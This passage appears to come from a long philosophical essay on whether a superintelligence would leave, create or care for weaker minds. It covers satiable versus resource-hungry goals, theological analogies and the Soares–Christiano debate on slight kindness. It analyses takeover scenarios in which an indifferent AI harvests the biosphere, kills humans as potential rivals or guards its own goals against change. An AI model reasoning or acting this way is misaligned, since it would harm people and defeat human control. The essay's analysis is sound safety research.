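Tarsney thinks the thesis contains some truth. He treats an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes, and he values each position by the best prospect the agent can reach from it. If one position offers every prospect that another does and some extra ones, it is at least as good for any goal and better for some. But many positions can't be ranked this way. A ship owner and a farm owner can each do things the other can't, so we can't say who has more power until we know what they want. Tarsney concludes that knowing power is useful may often help us little in predicting what an agent will do. He thinks it helps more when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, because the agent could then bring about almost any outcome it wanted.

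His result differs from Gallow's partly because his agents care only about final outcomes, so they value two routes to the same outcome equally. Gallow's Sia can also have desires about the route. She might want digits of pi but dislike interrupting her calculations to conquer anybody. Which assumption is more realistic depends on how machines get their goals. Gallow doesn't consider training, and ends by calling for empirical work on what AI systems will want.

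This leaves the weaker claim that resources and power would help with most goals, and that an agent will probably seek them if the costs are low, if getting them destroys nothing it values, and if they would add much to what it already has. Advanced technology would let a superintelligence get them with little effort and material, though Gallow objects that a cost is just something an agent doesn't want, so calling the costs low already assumes something about its desires. How much the extra resources would add depends on the shape of its goal.

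### Goals that fill up

A resource-satiable goal, such as having a comfortable house, is one that a modest amount of resources satisfies almost completely. With a resource-hungry goal, such as owning as much land as possible, each further unit of resources is worth about as much as the last. Kind goals can be resource-hungry too, since a machine that wants there to be as many happy minds as possible has as much use for another galaxy as one that wants as many paperclips as possible.

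In his 2024 draft, Bostrom illustrates satiable values with a choice between the use of one galaxy for certain and a 1% chance of a hundred galaxies. Both options bring one galaxy on average, so an agent that values every additional galaxy equally would be indifferent between them, and would take the gamble if the chance rose to 1.1%. Bostrom thinks that humans would much rather have the certain galaxy, and that our values are therefore quite satiable.

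He doesn't claim to know which kind of goal a machine would have, but he considers the possibility that hungry goals are more common when alignment fails, that is, when a machine ends up with goals its makers didn't intend. Thorstad describes a small case that suggests how this could happen. Researchers trained a program to open chests with keys, and it came to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Opening chests takes only as many keys as there are locks, but a goal of collecting keys has no such limit. Thorstad doubts that systems with much broader training would go wrong like this, and says that any current language model can explain why it would be a mistake. Understanding the mistake offers some protection against making it, though people still hoard things they know they will never use.

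### Fourteen galaxies

Suppose that a superintelligence controls R galaxies, keeps *s* of them and gives the rest to others. What it keeps is worth 1 − e<sup>−*s*</sup> to it. The first galaxy is then worth 0.63, the second 0.23 and the third 0.09, and no number of galaxies is worth more than 1. Each galaxy it gives away is worth *w* to it, and *w* is one millionth. It ranks its options by

1 − e<sup>−*s*</sup> + *w*(R − *s*)

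Once the machine has *s* galaxies, keeping slightly more is worth e<sup>−*s*</sup> per galaxy, and giving slightly more away is worth *w* per galaxy. It should therefore keep galaxies until e<sup>−*s*</sup> falls to *w*, which happens when *s* is ln(1/*w*) = ln(10<sup>6</sup>), or about 13.8. If it can keep only whole galaxies, it keeps fourteen, because the fourteenth is worth 1.4 millionths to it and the fifteenth half a millionth. If R is a billion, it gives away 999,999,986.

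Now suppose the goal has no limit, so that every galaxy the machine keeps is worth 1. The machine ranks its options by *s* + *w*(R − *s*). A galaxy it keeps is always worth a million times as much as one it gives away, so it gives none away, however large R is.

This is how many of a billion galaxies each machine keeps, to the nearest whole galaxy, at different weights:

| Weight on others, per galaxy | Satiable goal | Hungry goal |
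|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | All |
| 10<sup>−12</sup> | 28 | All |
| 10<sup>−6</sup> | 14 | All |
| 0.9 | None | All |

The shape of a machine's goal can matter more than the weight it gives to others. An insatiable machine that values others' galaxies nearly as much as its own still gives them nothing, while a satiable machine gives them almost everything even if its weight on others is only a trillionth. If the satiable machine's weight falls from a millionth to a trillionth, the others get only fourteen fewer galaxies.

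These weights matter more than their size suggests, because they apply to every galaxy. At one millionth per galaxy, a billion galaxies are worth 1,000 to the machine if others have them, but never more than 1 if it keeps them. This result depends on abundance, since the same machine would keep all the galaxies if there were only ten. What it would give up by sparing the Earth, where it presumably starts out, is a separate calculation. The example also assumes that the machine's concern for others is never fully satisfied. If it only wanted a few particular people to be comfortable, it would soon have no reason to give more away.

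If *w* is zero, having its own needs met does not make the machine generous. It would keep a fifteenth galaxy that it valued very little, because it would gain nothing by giving it away. Even if fourteen galaxies satisfied it completely, it would have no reason to give the others to anyone, and perhaps no motive to do anything further.

### Making sure

A machine may keep taking resources even if its goal has a definite end. Bostrom imagines one whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they all meet the specification. Each check is less useful than the one before, but if checking has no downside and the machine has nothing better to do, it keeps checking. A superintelligence whose goals concerned only its home planet might also harvest the rest of the cosmos, to build computers that work out better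 ways of running the planet and to build ever stronger defences around it.

The formula from the galaxy example fits these cases if we read 1 − e<sup>−*s*</sup> as the machine's chance of success with *s* galaxies. With fourteen galaxies, the chance of failure is below one in a million. An indifferent machine keeps using more galaxies for itself, but a machine with *w* at one millionth stops at fourteen, because giving the next galaxy away is a better use of it.

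Sharadin's example of wanting a stick of gum seems to avoid the problem, but partly because he wants the gum right now and has no time to make sure he gets it. If he cared only about buying some gum by next year, he could spend a million dollars guarding the shop.

The machine would also stop at fourteen galaxies if it gave the trouble of acquiring each one a weight of a millionth, though it would then leave the rest unclaimed and give nobody anything. Bostrom suggests in a 2024 draft that it could be technically easier to give a superintelligence a highly satiable goal than to align it fully with what humans want. Designers who did this would also have to make acquiring things some trouble for it or give it some concern for others, since a satiable goal alone wouldn't stop it from taking more.

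### Does abundance make people generous?

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss the hopeful argument as it applies to people, who might become millions or billions of times richer once AI has automated the economy. Most people have some selfish wants, which are usually satisfied quickly, and some altruistic ones, which are satisfied slowly or never. So even someone with a weak wish to do good should end up spending almost all of a vast fortune on it. The same reasoning applies to the satiable machine with fourteen galaxies.

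Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* argues that selfish wants can also be nearly linear, meaning that each extra unit of resources satisfies them almost as much as the last. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want as many blissful copies of themselves as possible. Others might want more and more shrines to their own image, or more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has. MacAskill's summary of the essay mentions people who might collect galaxies like stamps.

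Even a very small amount of this would undo the result in the galaxy example. Suppose the satiable machine also collects galaxies, and each one in its collection is worth two millionths to it. It now keeps thirteen galaxies for its main purposes and adds all the rest to its collection, leaving none for the others, because two millionths is more than one millionth. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that most resources would go to whichever wants take the most to satisfy, but these could be selfish or serve a misguided ideology. Abundance could even make people harder to bargain with, because once their modest wants are met, only the wants that are hard to satisfy remain.

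They use billionaires as evidence about real people. They estimate that billionaires give away 6% of their potential earnings, assuming a total wealth of about $16 trillion and a 5% return, or $800 billion a year. MacAskill goes further in his summary, saying that billionaires give barely a greater fraction of their wealth than the middle class does, despite being many orders of magnitude richer.

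The essay's figures can't establish that comparison, because the result depends on whether giving is measured against income or wealth. Billionaires give about $50 billion a year, which is only about 0.3% of their wealth. Suppose a family earns $80,000 a year, owns $200,000 in savings and property, and gives away $1,600. It gives 2% of its income and 0.8% of its wealth. Billionaires give about three times as large a share of their income as this family does, but less than half as large a share of their wealth. A proper check would need figures for both groups on the same measure, and would have to count bequests, since some rich people give most of their money late in life or when they die. Without such figures, MacAskill's claim is plausible but unconfirmed.

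On either measure, billionaires are nothing like the machine that keeps fourteen galaxies and gives away the rest. They presumably don't spend most of the other $750 billion on comforts. Much of it probably goes back into investments, because they mean to give later, want to keep control of their companies or simply like having more. Liking to have more would be a hungry want of the kind Moorhouse and MacAskill describe. It fits less well with Bostrom's view that human values are quite satiable, although a few billion dollars is far less than a galaxy, and people may have enough somewhere in between.

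Moorhouse and MacAskill expect abundance to raise the share of resources that goes to altruism, but they don't think it is a strong reason to expect that most resources will. Their argument also starts from people who already have some wish to do good, which an indifferent superintelligence would lack.

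## What might lead it to create, teach or look after other minds?

A superintelligence that had everything it needed would still require a motive to create, teach or look after other minds. Theologians have long asked a similar question about why a perfect God, who lacks nothing, would make a world. Their oldest answer is that a good being naturally shares its goodness. More recent writers have suggested other motives, including curiosity, aims that are never finished, the value of variety, dependence on living things and something like parental feeling.

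### Goodness that shares itself

In Plato's dialogue *Timaeus*, the maker of the world makes it because he is good. A good being feels no envy, so he "desired that all should be, so far as possible, like unto Himself", in the translation on Perseids, a site for ancient texts. He takes visible matter already in restless motion and improves it. The finished world is one living creature that contains all the living creatures akin to it, according to an excerpt titled *The Cause of the Origin of the World is the Goodness*.

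Medieval philosophers turned this into a principle, that the good is "diffusive of itself and being". *Mystery and Explanation in Aquinas's Account of Creation* (Liccione, 1995) describes how Thomas Aquinas used it in the thirteenth century. Aquinas thought that whenever something acts, it passes on some of its own goodness and makes things that resemble it. God's creatures therefore resemble God, and God made many kinds because no single kind could represent his goodness adequately.

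The argument needs three premises to apply to superintelligence: the system is good, good agents tend to pass on their goodness, and other minds can receive it. The system could pass on its goodness by creating minds or teaching existing ones, but merely sparing them would pass on very little.

The tendency could be a compulsion or only an inclination. The philosopher Norman Kretzmann argued in 1983 that a good God has to create something. Some readers take the principle behind his argument to mean only that goodness attracts things, as a goal attracts whoever pursues it. Kretzmann objected that if nothing existed except God, his goodness would attract only himself, and nothing in that would lead him to create. He concluded that goodness must by its nature produce things, so God could choose which world to make but couldn't choose to make none. According to *Norman Kretzmann on Aquinas's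 attribution of will and of freedom to create* (2003), Kretzmann thought Aquinas shouldn't have denied this. Rapaglia answers in *Must God create a world?* that for Aquinas, goodness consists in being a perfection and therefore desirable, not chiefly in producing anything.

Liccione's own answer is that a reason for doing something needn't be a reason for doing it rather than something else. Suppose a husband wants to do something kind for his wife one evening, and has time either to take her to the cinema or to cook her dinner. His wish explains whichever he does, but not why he chose it over the other. God's goodness could likewise explain why he made a world without having forced him to make one.

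The cinema and the dinner are both kind, though, whereas the alternative to creating a world is creating nothing. Liccione can treat creating and not creating as equally good because, for Aquinas, God already contains all possible goodness and a world adds none. A superintelligence doesn't contain all possible goodness, so if it made a million happy minds, there might well be more good than before. A machine that wanted as much good as possible would then have a reason to make them, so the argument could be stronger for a machine than for God.

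The idea that a mind wants to multiply what it loves could also imply too much. The historian Arthur Lovejoy thought that Aquinas was committed to a God who creates everything he understands to be possible, partly because Aquinas writes that we want the things we love to be multiplied. Liccione replies that someone can want to be perfect without wanting as many beings like himself as possible. He adds that not all possible things could exist together. A superintelligence that did want to multiply whatever it loved would need a lot of resources, and it might remove existing minds to make room for better ones.

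A superintelligence could share whatever is good in it by copying itself, which would do nothing for humans. Similarly, Cohoe (2022) points out in *To What Extent Must Creatures Return to the One?* that many religious thinkers describe God's goodness as flowing out without any material world. The ancient philosopher Plotinus thought that a perfect Intellect flows from the first principle, and Christians hold that God the Father eternally produces the Son. On these views, there is less reason to create anything else.

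Cohoe asks how generous a good creator has to be to its creatures. Aquinas requires only that God give each creature what its nature calls for, so a mollusc gets surroundings in which it can feed, grow and reproduce. The early Christian writers Origen and Gregory of Nyssa held that God will eventually bring every rational creature to the best possible end, which for them is union with God. Cohoe thinks that anyone who says God wants to make things better for his creatures is under pressure to accept this more demanding view. God could still choose among infinitely many ways of doing it, but Cohoe compares this to a diner who has to leave a tip and can choose how to pay. A superintelligence that followed Aquinas's view would give humans a decent habitat, while one that followed the more demanding view would keep raising us towards its own level.

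### Contented gods

In *De Rerum Natura* (translated by Christopher Kelk, 2022), the Roman poet Lucretius argued that contented gods would never have bothered to make us. People take pleasure in new things when the old ones have troubled them, he reasoned, but the gods had long lived in tranquillity and had nothing to tempt them to change. Nor could they have made us for anything we would give in return. Leaving us unmade wouldn't have hurt us either, because the wish to go on living while life is pleasant belongs only to those who have already tasted life.

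He also asks where the gods would have got the idea of a human being, with no model to copy. A superintelligence wouldn't have that difficulty, since it would have billions of humans as models. But the rest of the argument applies closely to a machine that has completed its resource-satiable goal and gives no weight to others, because such a machine lacks nothing and so has nothing to do.

Lucretius assumes that a contented being has no reason to act. That seems false of people, who hum, dance and throw sticks for their dogs when nothing is wrong. Liccione cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's suggestion that God creates out of "sheer exuberance". A contented superintelligence could be exuberant too, if its designers or training happened to make it so. But exuberance doesn't favour making minds over other activities.

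An altruistic machine's reasons to create new minds depend on whether it cares about total welfare or only about the welfare of minds that already exist. Suppose that ten minds exist, each with a welfare of 5, and the machine could add ten more with the same welfare. Creating them would raise the total from 50 to 100 but change nothing for the existing ten, so a machine that cares only about existing minds would have no more reason to do it than Lucretius's gods had to create us. Lucretius's claim that the unborn can't be hurt doesn't settle which view is right, because someone who cares about the total can agree with it and still think that a new happy life is good.

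### Free to care and free not to

*Why Might God create?* describes two extreme answers to the theologians' question. Spinoza thought that God could have no reason to create anything other than himself, and Leibniz reasoned that God would have to make the best possible world. The philosopher Mark Murphy's book *God's Own Ethics* (2017) takes a position between them. He summarises it in *Divine Rationality, Divine Morality, and Divine Love*, where he says that a perfect being may sensibly make creatures and help them to do well, but may also decline without needing a reason.

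Murphy relies on a distinction between requiring and justifying reasons. If someone has a requiring reason to act, it is irrational not to act unless something counts against acting. A justifying reason makes an action rational but leaves the agent free to skip it. He thinks the welfare of creatures gives God only justifying reasons.

Murphy begins by arguing that four standard explanations of why humans have to care about each other don't give a perfect being a requiring reason to look after creatures. Hobbes's explanation depends on our being able to hurt each other and needing to cooperate. Hume's depends on sympathy, which we happen to feel. Aristotle's depends on what makes someone a good member of our kind. Kant's depends on consistency: if my pain matters, so does the pain of other people, who are just as real as I am.

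A superintelligence would resemble his God in several of these respects. It might have nothing to fear from humans, no need for their cooperation and no sympathy, and it would be a different kind of being. Kant's explanation is harder to dismiss, because a superintelligence would still be one finite agent among others. But Gibbard's coherent Caligula, who consistently wants suffering, suggests that consistency alone wouldn't make it care.

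The positive half of Murphy's case doesn't carry over to machines. In a review of *God's Own Ethics*, Duncan (2018) explains that this half rests on the ideas that God is more sovereign if he has more discretion and that creatures are good only by sharing in God's goodness. A superintelligence has no claim to perfect sovereignty and isn't the source of all value. If the welfare of creatures gives ordinary agents requiring reasons, nothing in Murphy's theology exempts a machine.

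Duncan doesn't accept the exemption even for God. He imagines finding a button that would end malaria with no bad side effects, and declining to press it because he doesn't want to concern himself with malaria for even a moment. We would think he was missing a very strong reason to press it, and he doesn't see why a perfect being would be different. This is a good objection about what a superintelligence ought to do, but it is weaker as a prediction of what one would do, since a machine could ignore malaria even if it were wrong to.

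Murphy does place one firm limit on God, who never intends evil, but the limit doesn't cover evil that he merely foresees. If God used evolution to produce humans, for instance, Murphy says he made use of our ancestors' early deaths without intending them. Duncan finds the distinction too thin, and it would give people little protection from a superintelligence. A machine that turned the solar system into computers to prove the Riemann Hypothesis would foresee people's deaths without intending them.

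A being might care for other minds even if it had no duty to. Wilson, in *Murphy's Anselmian theism and the problem of evil*, argues that God's reasons to promote our welfare could move him more than any others, even if they don't require him to act. Murphy also thinks that a perfect being could bind itself, for example by promising that anyone who obeys it will have a better life overall than they would have had otherwise. His critic Jeff Jordan notes that a life could be better in this way and still not be worth living, which matters if a superintelligence offers to guide us on such terms. Murphy would still advise obedience, but he agrees that a being that left us with such lives wouldn't count as loving us.

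None of these writers explains where goodness comes from. Plato's maker and Aquinas's God are both good from the start. The argument gives a superintelligence a reason to create or teach only if it is good rather than indifferent.

### Curiosity

A curious machine might take an interest in us without being good. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has a precise theory of what interest is, which he sets out in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008). A learner stores what it has observed in as few bits as it can, and it saves bits whenever it discovers a pattern. Its reward for learning is the number of bits it saves:

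reward = *L*<sub>old</sub> − *L*<sub>new</sub>

where *L*<sub>old</sub> is the length of its record before it learned something and *L*<sub>new</sub> is the length of the same record afterwards. A dark room is boring because the learner can already predict it. Television static is boring too, because it contains no pattern to find. Things are interesting when the learner doesn't understand them yet but is getting better at it.

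Suppose a machine has a million-bit record of life in a village. In the first year it discovers the daily routines, in the second it works out who is related to whom, and in the third it picks up some rarer customs. The remaining 400,000 bits are noise.

| Year | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 600,000 | 400,000 |
| 2 | 600,000 | 450,000 | 150,000 |
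| 3 | 450,000 | 400,000 | 50,000 |
| 4 | 400,000 | 400,000 | 0 |

The rewards add up to 600,000, the difference between the first length and the last, because the intermediate lengths cancel out. However well the machine learns, its total reward from this record can't exceed the original length minus the shortest possible length, and it gets no further reward once it understands the village.

The villagers will keep producing new records, but these bring a reward only if they contain patterns the machine hasn't learned. If people keep doing what it expects, apart from some random variation, it learns nothing more from them. A faster learner also learns the patterns sooner, so a superintelligence might lose interest in us quite quickly.

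Schmidhuber has said that very intelligent machines will be fascinated by life and by their origins in human civilisation, at least until they understand them, and that they will also be drawn to the much greater opportunities in space. Elon Musk was more hopeful when he launched his company xAI in 2023. He argued that an AI that tried to understand the universe would be on humanity's side, because humanity is more interesting than its absence.

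Even if that is true, it might not save anyone. The machine would compare humanity with whatever else it could do with the same matter, such as simulating a thousand alien ecosystems, rather than with empty space. In the third year the village yields 50,000 bits. If a new simulation using similar resources yields 400,000 bits in its first year, a machine whose only goal is compression progress will switch. It might keep a detailed scan of the village in case it missed something, but it wouldn't need to keep the villagers alive to do that.

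Being interested in other minds also doesn't mean caring about them. Biologists find fruit flies fascinating, but they breed them with defects and dissect them. In an interview, Musk compared a curious AI's attitude to us with our attitude to chimpanzees, which we could wipe out but are glad to have. But chimpanzees are endangered, and American laboratories were still doing invasive experiments on them this century, often because they are so like us. In the notation G + *w*W, curiosity adds to G and leaves *w* at zero.

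Curiosity gives a superintelligence a reason to keep some humans for study and to create new minds as experiments. It could also favour teaching, because new mathematics or instruments might make a civilisation that has become predictable do something surprising. But a famine might also have that effect, and curiosity alone gives the superintelligence no reason to prefer teaching unless it expects to learn more from it.

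### Aims that are never finished

A machine that only compresses what it observes was given its aim. The philosopher Peter Wolfendale, in *The Revenge of Reason* (2025), thinks that a real superintelligence would have to set its own ends, and that this takes a capacity he calls aesthetic. On a minimal reading, this capacity has little to do with prettiness and is the ability to pursue something when nobody can say in advance exactly what would count as success, and to work that out through practice. A novelist often can't describe the book she is trying to write when she begins it, unlike someone computing a million digits of pi, who knows from the start what finishing would be. The novelist recognises that a chapter is wrong, changes it, and understands her aim better as a result.

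If Wolfendale is right, the machine that maximises paperclips isn't a superintelligence in the full sense, however capable it is, because it can't ask what else would be worth doing. This resembles Müller and Cannon's claim that a general intelligence would question its goals, but Wolfendale adds an account of how it could do so. Like the novelist, it wouldn't need a final standard in order to begin.

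Open-ended aims also give a contented being something to do. The philosopher Kieran Setiya (2017) distinguishes activities that we can complete, such as walking home, from ones that have no point of completion, such as going for a walk. A superintelligence that lacked nothing might still take up activities of the second kind, and bringing up other minds could be one of them. A mind that sets its own ends will surprise its teacher, and nobody can specify in advance what turning out well would mean for it. This is a reason to create minds, and perhaps to teach them without directing them closely.

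But other minds are only one of many open-ended projects, along with mathematics and music. A machine could have the capacity Wolfendale describes and no interest in beauty, empathy or love. It could also make minds the way novelists make characters. Anna Karenina's misery is part of what makes the book good, so Tolstoy had no reason to spare her. If the minds it made could suffer, a superintelligence with excellent literary judgement would be terrible to live under. Wolfendale's view gives us some reason to expect a superintelligence to do more than make paperclips, but very little reason to expect it to be kind.

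### The value of variety

John Smart, who studies the long-term future of technology, proposes in his transcension hypothesis (2012) that advanced civilisations value other minds and deliberately stay away from them. They would move into smaller, denser and more efficient forms of computing rather than spread through the galaxy, until they lived in something like a black hole. There they might eventually merge with other civilisations that had done the same.

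Smart borrows a premise from Steven Dick, a historian of astronomy, who holds that advanced civilisations will try to increase their intelligence above almost everything else. Civilisations that have developed separately know different things, so each has something to offer when they meet. If an advanced civilisation broadcasts what it knows, the young ones that receive the message will develop along the same lines, and that variety will be lost. Smart infers that there is an ethical rule against one-way messages, which would explain why we haven't heard from anyone.

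Separate development might be very valuable because it makes civilisations less likely to all miss the same idea. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each civilisation has an even chance of missing some important idea. If ten civilisations develop independently, the chance that they all miss it is 1 in 1,024, but if nine of them copy the tenth, the chance is 1 in 2. A patient superintelligence that wanted the idea would therefore do better to leave the other nine alone. If it had no neighbours, it could create some civilisations, keep them apart and wait for one to find the idea.

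But civilisations that are left alone may die. If five of the ten destroy themselves, the chance that all the survivors miss the idea rises to 1 in 32. A superintelligence that cared about variety might do better to prevent the wars, if it could do so without teaching anyone physics. Smart has to assume that contact destroys more variety than silence does, and he can't show this from the one civilisation we know of. Contact sometimes adds variety, as when jazz grew out of African and European music.

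Variety also has little to do with how well anyone's life goes. A miserable civilisation can be as unusual as a happy one, and one of each may be enough for variety. The researchers Andrea Owe and Seth Baum (2024) think that diversity has some claim to be valuable for its own sake, but that other values often outweigh it. Smart's rule is hard to apply to a superintelligence built on Earth. It would probably have learned from our writing, and we would have been talking to it from the beginning, so it would have to leave to follow the rule.

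### Needing a living Earth

James Lovelock, the British scientist who developed the Gaia hypothesis, thought that electronic minds would have to stay on Earth and help preserve organic life. According to the hypothesis, living things keep the planet habitable by regulating its climate and chemistry. In *Novacene* (2019), he predicted that AI would give rise to a new kind of electronic life that thinks perhaps 10,000 times faster than we do. He expected these beings to regard us roughly as we regard plants. But the Sun is slowly getting hotter, and he thought that an overheated Earth would be as deadly for them as for us. He therefore expected them to need forests, plankton and other organic life to keep the planet cool.

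This motive is prudent, and it gives a reason to preserve life but not to create or teach other minds. It isn't obviously a reason to preserve humans, though Lovelock was more hopeful about our place, at least at first. Plants and microbes do most of the regulating, and people have lately been warming the planet. A machine that wanted only a stable climate might keep the algae and remove the industry.

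The bigger problem is that the need might not last. Computers don't breathe, and they don't have to be on Earth. A superintelligence could put a sunshade in orbit, cool its machines by other means, or move somewhere colder. If it thinks 10,000 times faster than a human, as Lovelock suggests, it might take a few weeks to solve an engineering problem that would take us centuries. Building the solution would still take physical time, but the Sun brightens by only about 1% in a hundred million years, and a superintelligence would have all that time to find a replacement for plankton.

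Dependence on humans might matter more in the early years, when machines still need human technicians, mines and power stations. A superintelligence that doesn't care about anybody could also behave well because it trades with weaker minds or fears stronger ones.

### Parents and children

The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" in his 1988 book of that name. He expected them to inherit our culture instead of our genes and then to outgrow us. The comparison suggests a reason for them to look after us, since many grown-up children support their elderly parents. But Moravec thought that humans would benefit from the machines' work only for a while, and that sooner or later the machines would leave to seek their fortunes and we would quietly fade away, a prospect he didn't find terrible.

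People who look after their parents usually grew up loving them, and have relatives and neighbours who would think badly of them if they didn't help. A machine wouldn't have either motive just because it was made in a human laboratory. Knowing where they came from isn't enough to make people grateful, since some cut off contact with their parents.

A superintelligence might also build successors to continue its work after it is gone, or to do that work in distant places. It would then have reason to create mainly minds that share its goals. For example, a superintelligence that wanted to make paperclips would build successors that also wanted to make them.

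At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, suggested that developers should try to build something like maternal instincts into AI, so that it would still care about us after it had become more powerful than we are. He said that the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. Hinton was proposing a design goal, not predicting that a superintelligence would develop such feelings by itself, and he admitted that he didn't know how to achieve it technically.

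He did suggest that the instinct might last, because most of these AI mothers wouldn't want us to die and so wouldn't want to get rid of it. That fits Bostrom's view that agents tend to protect their final goals. If developers could give a system a strong enough concern for humans, the system itself would help to preserve it.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who spoke at the same conference, thought Hinton had framed the problem wrongly, and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, preferred building cooperative relationships between people and AI to instilling human values in it. Yann LeCun was more sympathetic. He described Hinton's idea as a simplified version of what he had recommended for years, which was to hardwire objectives such as empathy and submission to humans into a system so that it can't act against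 them. He also noted that the drive to care for one's young seems to lead people and some other animals to look after helpless creatures of other species.

The same spillover could also go wrong. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size, because its instinct responds to a gaping mouth and begging calls regardless of whose chick it is. The instinct makes this mistake even though evolution had a very long time to refine it. Developers might train a system to respond to human smiles and requests for help, and find that it would rather look after simple artificial people than humans, because the artificial people smile more and ask for less.

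Maternal care is also partial. A mother may love her own children but do little for anyone else's, and she may harm strangers to protect her own. A superintelligence that felt this way about humans could be ruthless towards animals, aliens or other digital minds. For humans, though, Hinton's proposal has an advantage over the other arguments. It tries to raise *w* directly, so it doesn't need the machine to find us interesting or useful, but it works only if someone can find a way to raise *w*.

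| Argument | Act it supports | Weakest premise |
|---|---|---|
| Goodness shares itself | Creating minds and teaching them | The superintelligence is good to begin with |
| Curiosity | Keeping some minds for study; creating others as experiments | Humans stay more interesting than anything it could put in their place |
| Open-ended aims | Creating minds, and perhaps teaching them | Its open-ended projects include the good of other minds |
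| The value of variety | Leaving minds alone; creating separate civilisations | Contact destroys more variety than silence does |
| Needing a living Earth | Preserving life, though not necessarily humans | It can't find a substitute for living things |
| Parenthood, in Moravec's version | Looking after humans for a while | Machines would feel that they owe something to their makers |
| Parenthood, in Hinton's version (a design proposal) | Protecting and guiding humans | Developers can build the instinct and direct it at humans |

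## Would a slight concern for weaker minds be enough to keep them alive?

Hinton hopes for a machine that cares about people as a mother cares about her baby, but people might survive with much less concern than that. If a superintelligence gave up almost nothing by leaving people alone, it might do so even if it hardly cared about them. Slight kindness is a very small final concern that existing weaker agents get what they themselves want. In the notation G + *w*W, *w* is tiny but above zero, and W counts only the wants of minds that already exist.

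Researchers have argued since 2023 about whether a superintelligence would care slightly about weaker minds and whether that would be enough to keep them alive. The dispute began when Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published two short essays on LessWrong. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, disagreed at length in the comments.

### What an indifferent machine would do with the Earth

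In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers a machine whose *w* is exactly zero. Like Bostrom's Riemann Hypothesis agent, it would have a use for the things that keep people alive. Soares says from memory that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on a square metre. The Sun holds far more energy, and if the machine surrounds it with collectors or takes it apart, the Earth freezes. He argues that the machine can take everything, not only the Sun or the asteroids as some people suggest, as long as the biosphere holds more energy than the machine uses to extract it.

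By his figure, all life on Earth is worth about ten days of the sunlight that falls on the planet. The Sun puts out that much energy in less than a thousandth of a second. An indifferent machine would still take that energy because it would have no reason not to, but even a very weak reason to leave the biosphere alone might outweigh such a small gain.

Soares also thinks the machine would have a reason to get rid of people themselves. A species that has just built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a serious rival, and he expects killing people to be easier than watching them forever. One commenter replied that a superintelligence would have the resources to assign several superintelligent guards to every human.

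People often object that humans haven't killed all the cows. Soares says this is partly because we can't yet turn a cow's parts into anything we'd rather have. Horses lost most of their usefulness when cars arrived, and their numbers fell steeply. Those that remain are mostly here because some people like horses, so he concludes that we would need a superintelligence to like us.

Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* argues that we can't expect a machine to care whether other minds get what they want. Soares prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate, and few people would expect a machine to share that taste. He also wants everyone to have ice cream they enjoy, and alien minds to have whatever satisfies them. This wish is much more generous, but it is still a human one. An ant queen, for example, won't wish us well, even though we may hope that she gets what she wants.

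### Christiano's answer

Christiano accepts that a machine wouldn't automatically care about others, but he disputes the claim that it would probably not care at all. He thinks an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control of the world against human wishes, would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. He also thinks that handing over control would probably be a serious and irreversible mistake even if everyone lived.

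One of his reasons is that an AI would gain very little by killing humanity, by his guess between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Humanity produces roughly $100 trillion of goods and services a year, so for us a trillionth would be $100 a year. He says most human societies would spend much more than that on many things, including helping aliens, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

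His other reason is that we have observed one intelligent species, and it is slightly kind. He measures an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend helping weak agents get what they want. He thinks humanity's share is well over a millionth. Anyone confident that a machine's share would be below a trillionth therefore has to explain why it would be a million times less kind than we are.

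He also thinks that messy minds have more chances to be kind. Suppose that a mind has *n* separate preferences, and that each has a probability *p* of being a kind one, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one of them is kind is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a superintelligence has a thousand independent preferences, and each has a one in a thousand chance of being a concern for weaker minds, the chance that at least one of them is such a concern is 63%. If each has a one in a million chance, the total is only 0.1%, so having many preferences helps only if kindness isn't too rare to begin with. The preferences also may not be independent, since the same training produces all of them.

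Generalizing from humans alone can mislead us, particularly if we pick a trait because we noticed that humans have it. If we saw that humans like art and inferred that AIs will too, we would be like the Texas sharpshooter, who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. Christiano thinks kindness is different, because any species that built a powerful AI would want to know whether it would be kind, so we aren't asking just because we happen to be kind ourselves. That removes one source of bias, but we would still be generalizing from one example.

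Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute that Soares heads, thinks that human kindness depended on many accidents. In Christiano's summary of this view, our ancestors had to trade favours, lived mostly among allies, understood other people by empathising with them, and happened to develop religions. Christiano thinks the length of this list counts against Yudkowsky's argument, because if many ordinary circumstances each make a species a bit kinder, other minds will probably have met some that have the same effect. AI systems, for example, learn by imitating people who are often kind, and their developers reward them for at least seeming kind.

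Yudkowsky expects such training to instil something else. He argues that evolution favoured people who ate well and had many children, but produced people who like ice cream and use condoms. Christiano replies that evolution also gave us kindness that extends well beyond our families.

He grants one worrying difference. Evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were still fairly dim, but developers keep training an AI as it becomes cleverer. If kindness often reduced the system's reward, this longer training would eventually remove it. He doubts that kindness would reduce reward much, though that depends on what developers train for.

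### How kind are people?

Christiano's estimate for humanity is easy to check roughly. A millionth of what the world produces is about $100 million a year, and the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals alone takes in more than that. But people kill more than 80 billion land animals for food every year. Most are chickens, and many live in crowded sheds on factory farms. If we shared $100 million among all those animals, each would get about an eighth of a cent.

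A superintelligence could give us far more while using a far smaller share of its resources, because it would have so much and there are few of us. If each of Bostrom's hundred billion galaxies has a hundred billion stars, a trillionth of those stars is ten billion, more than one for every person alive.

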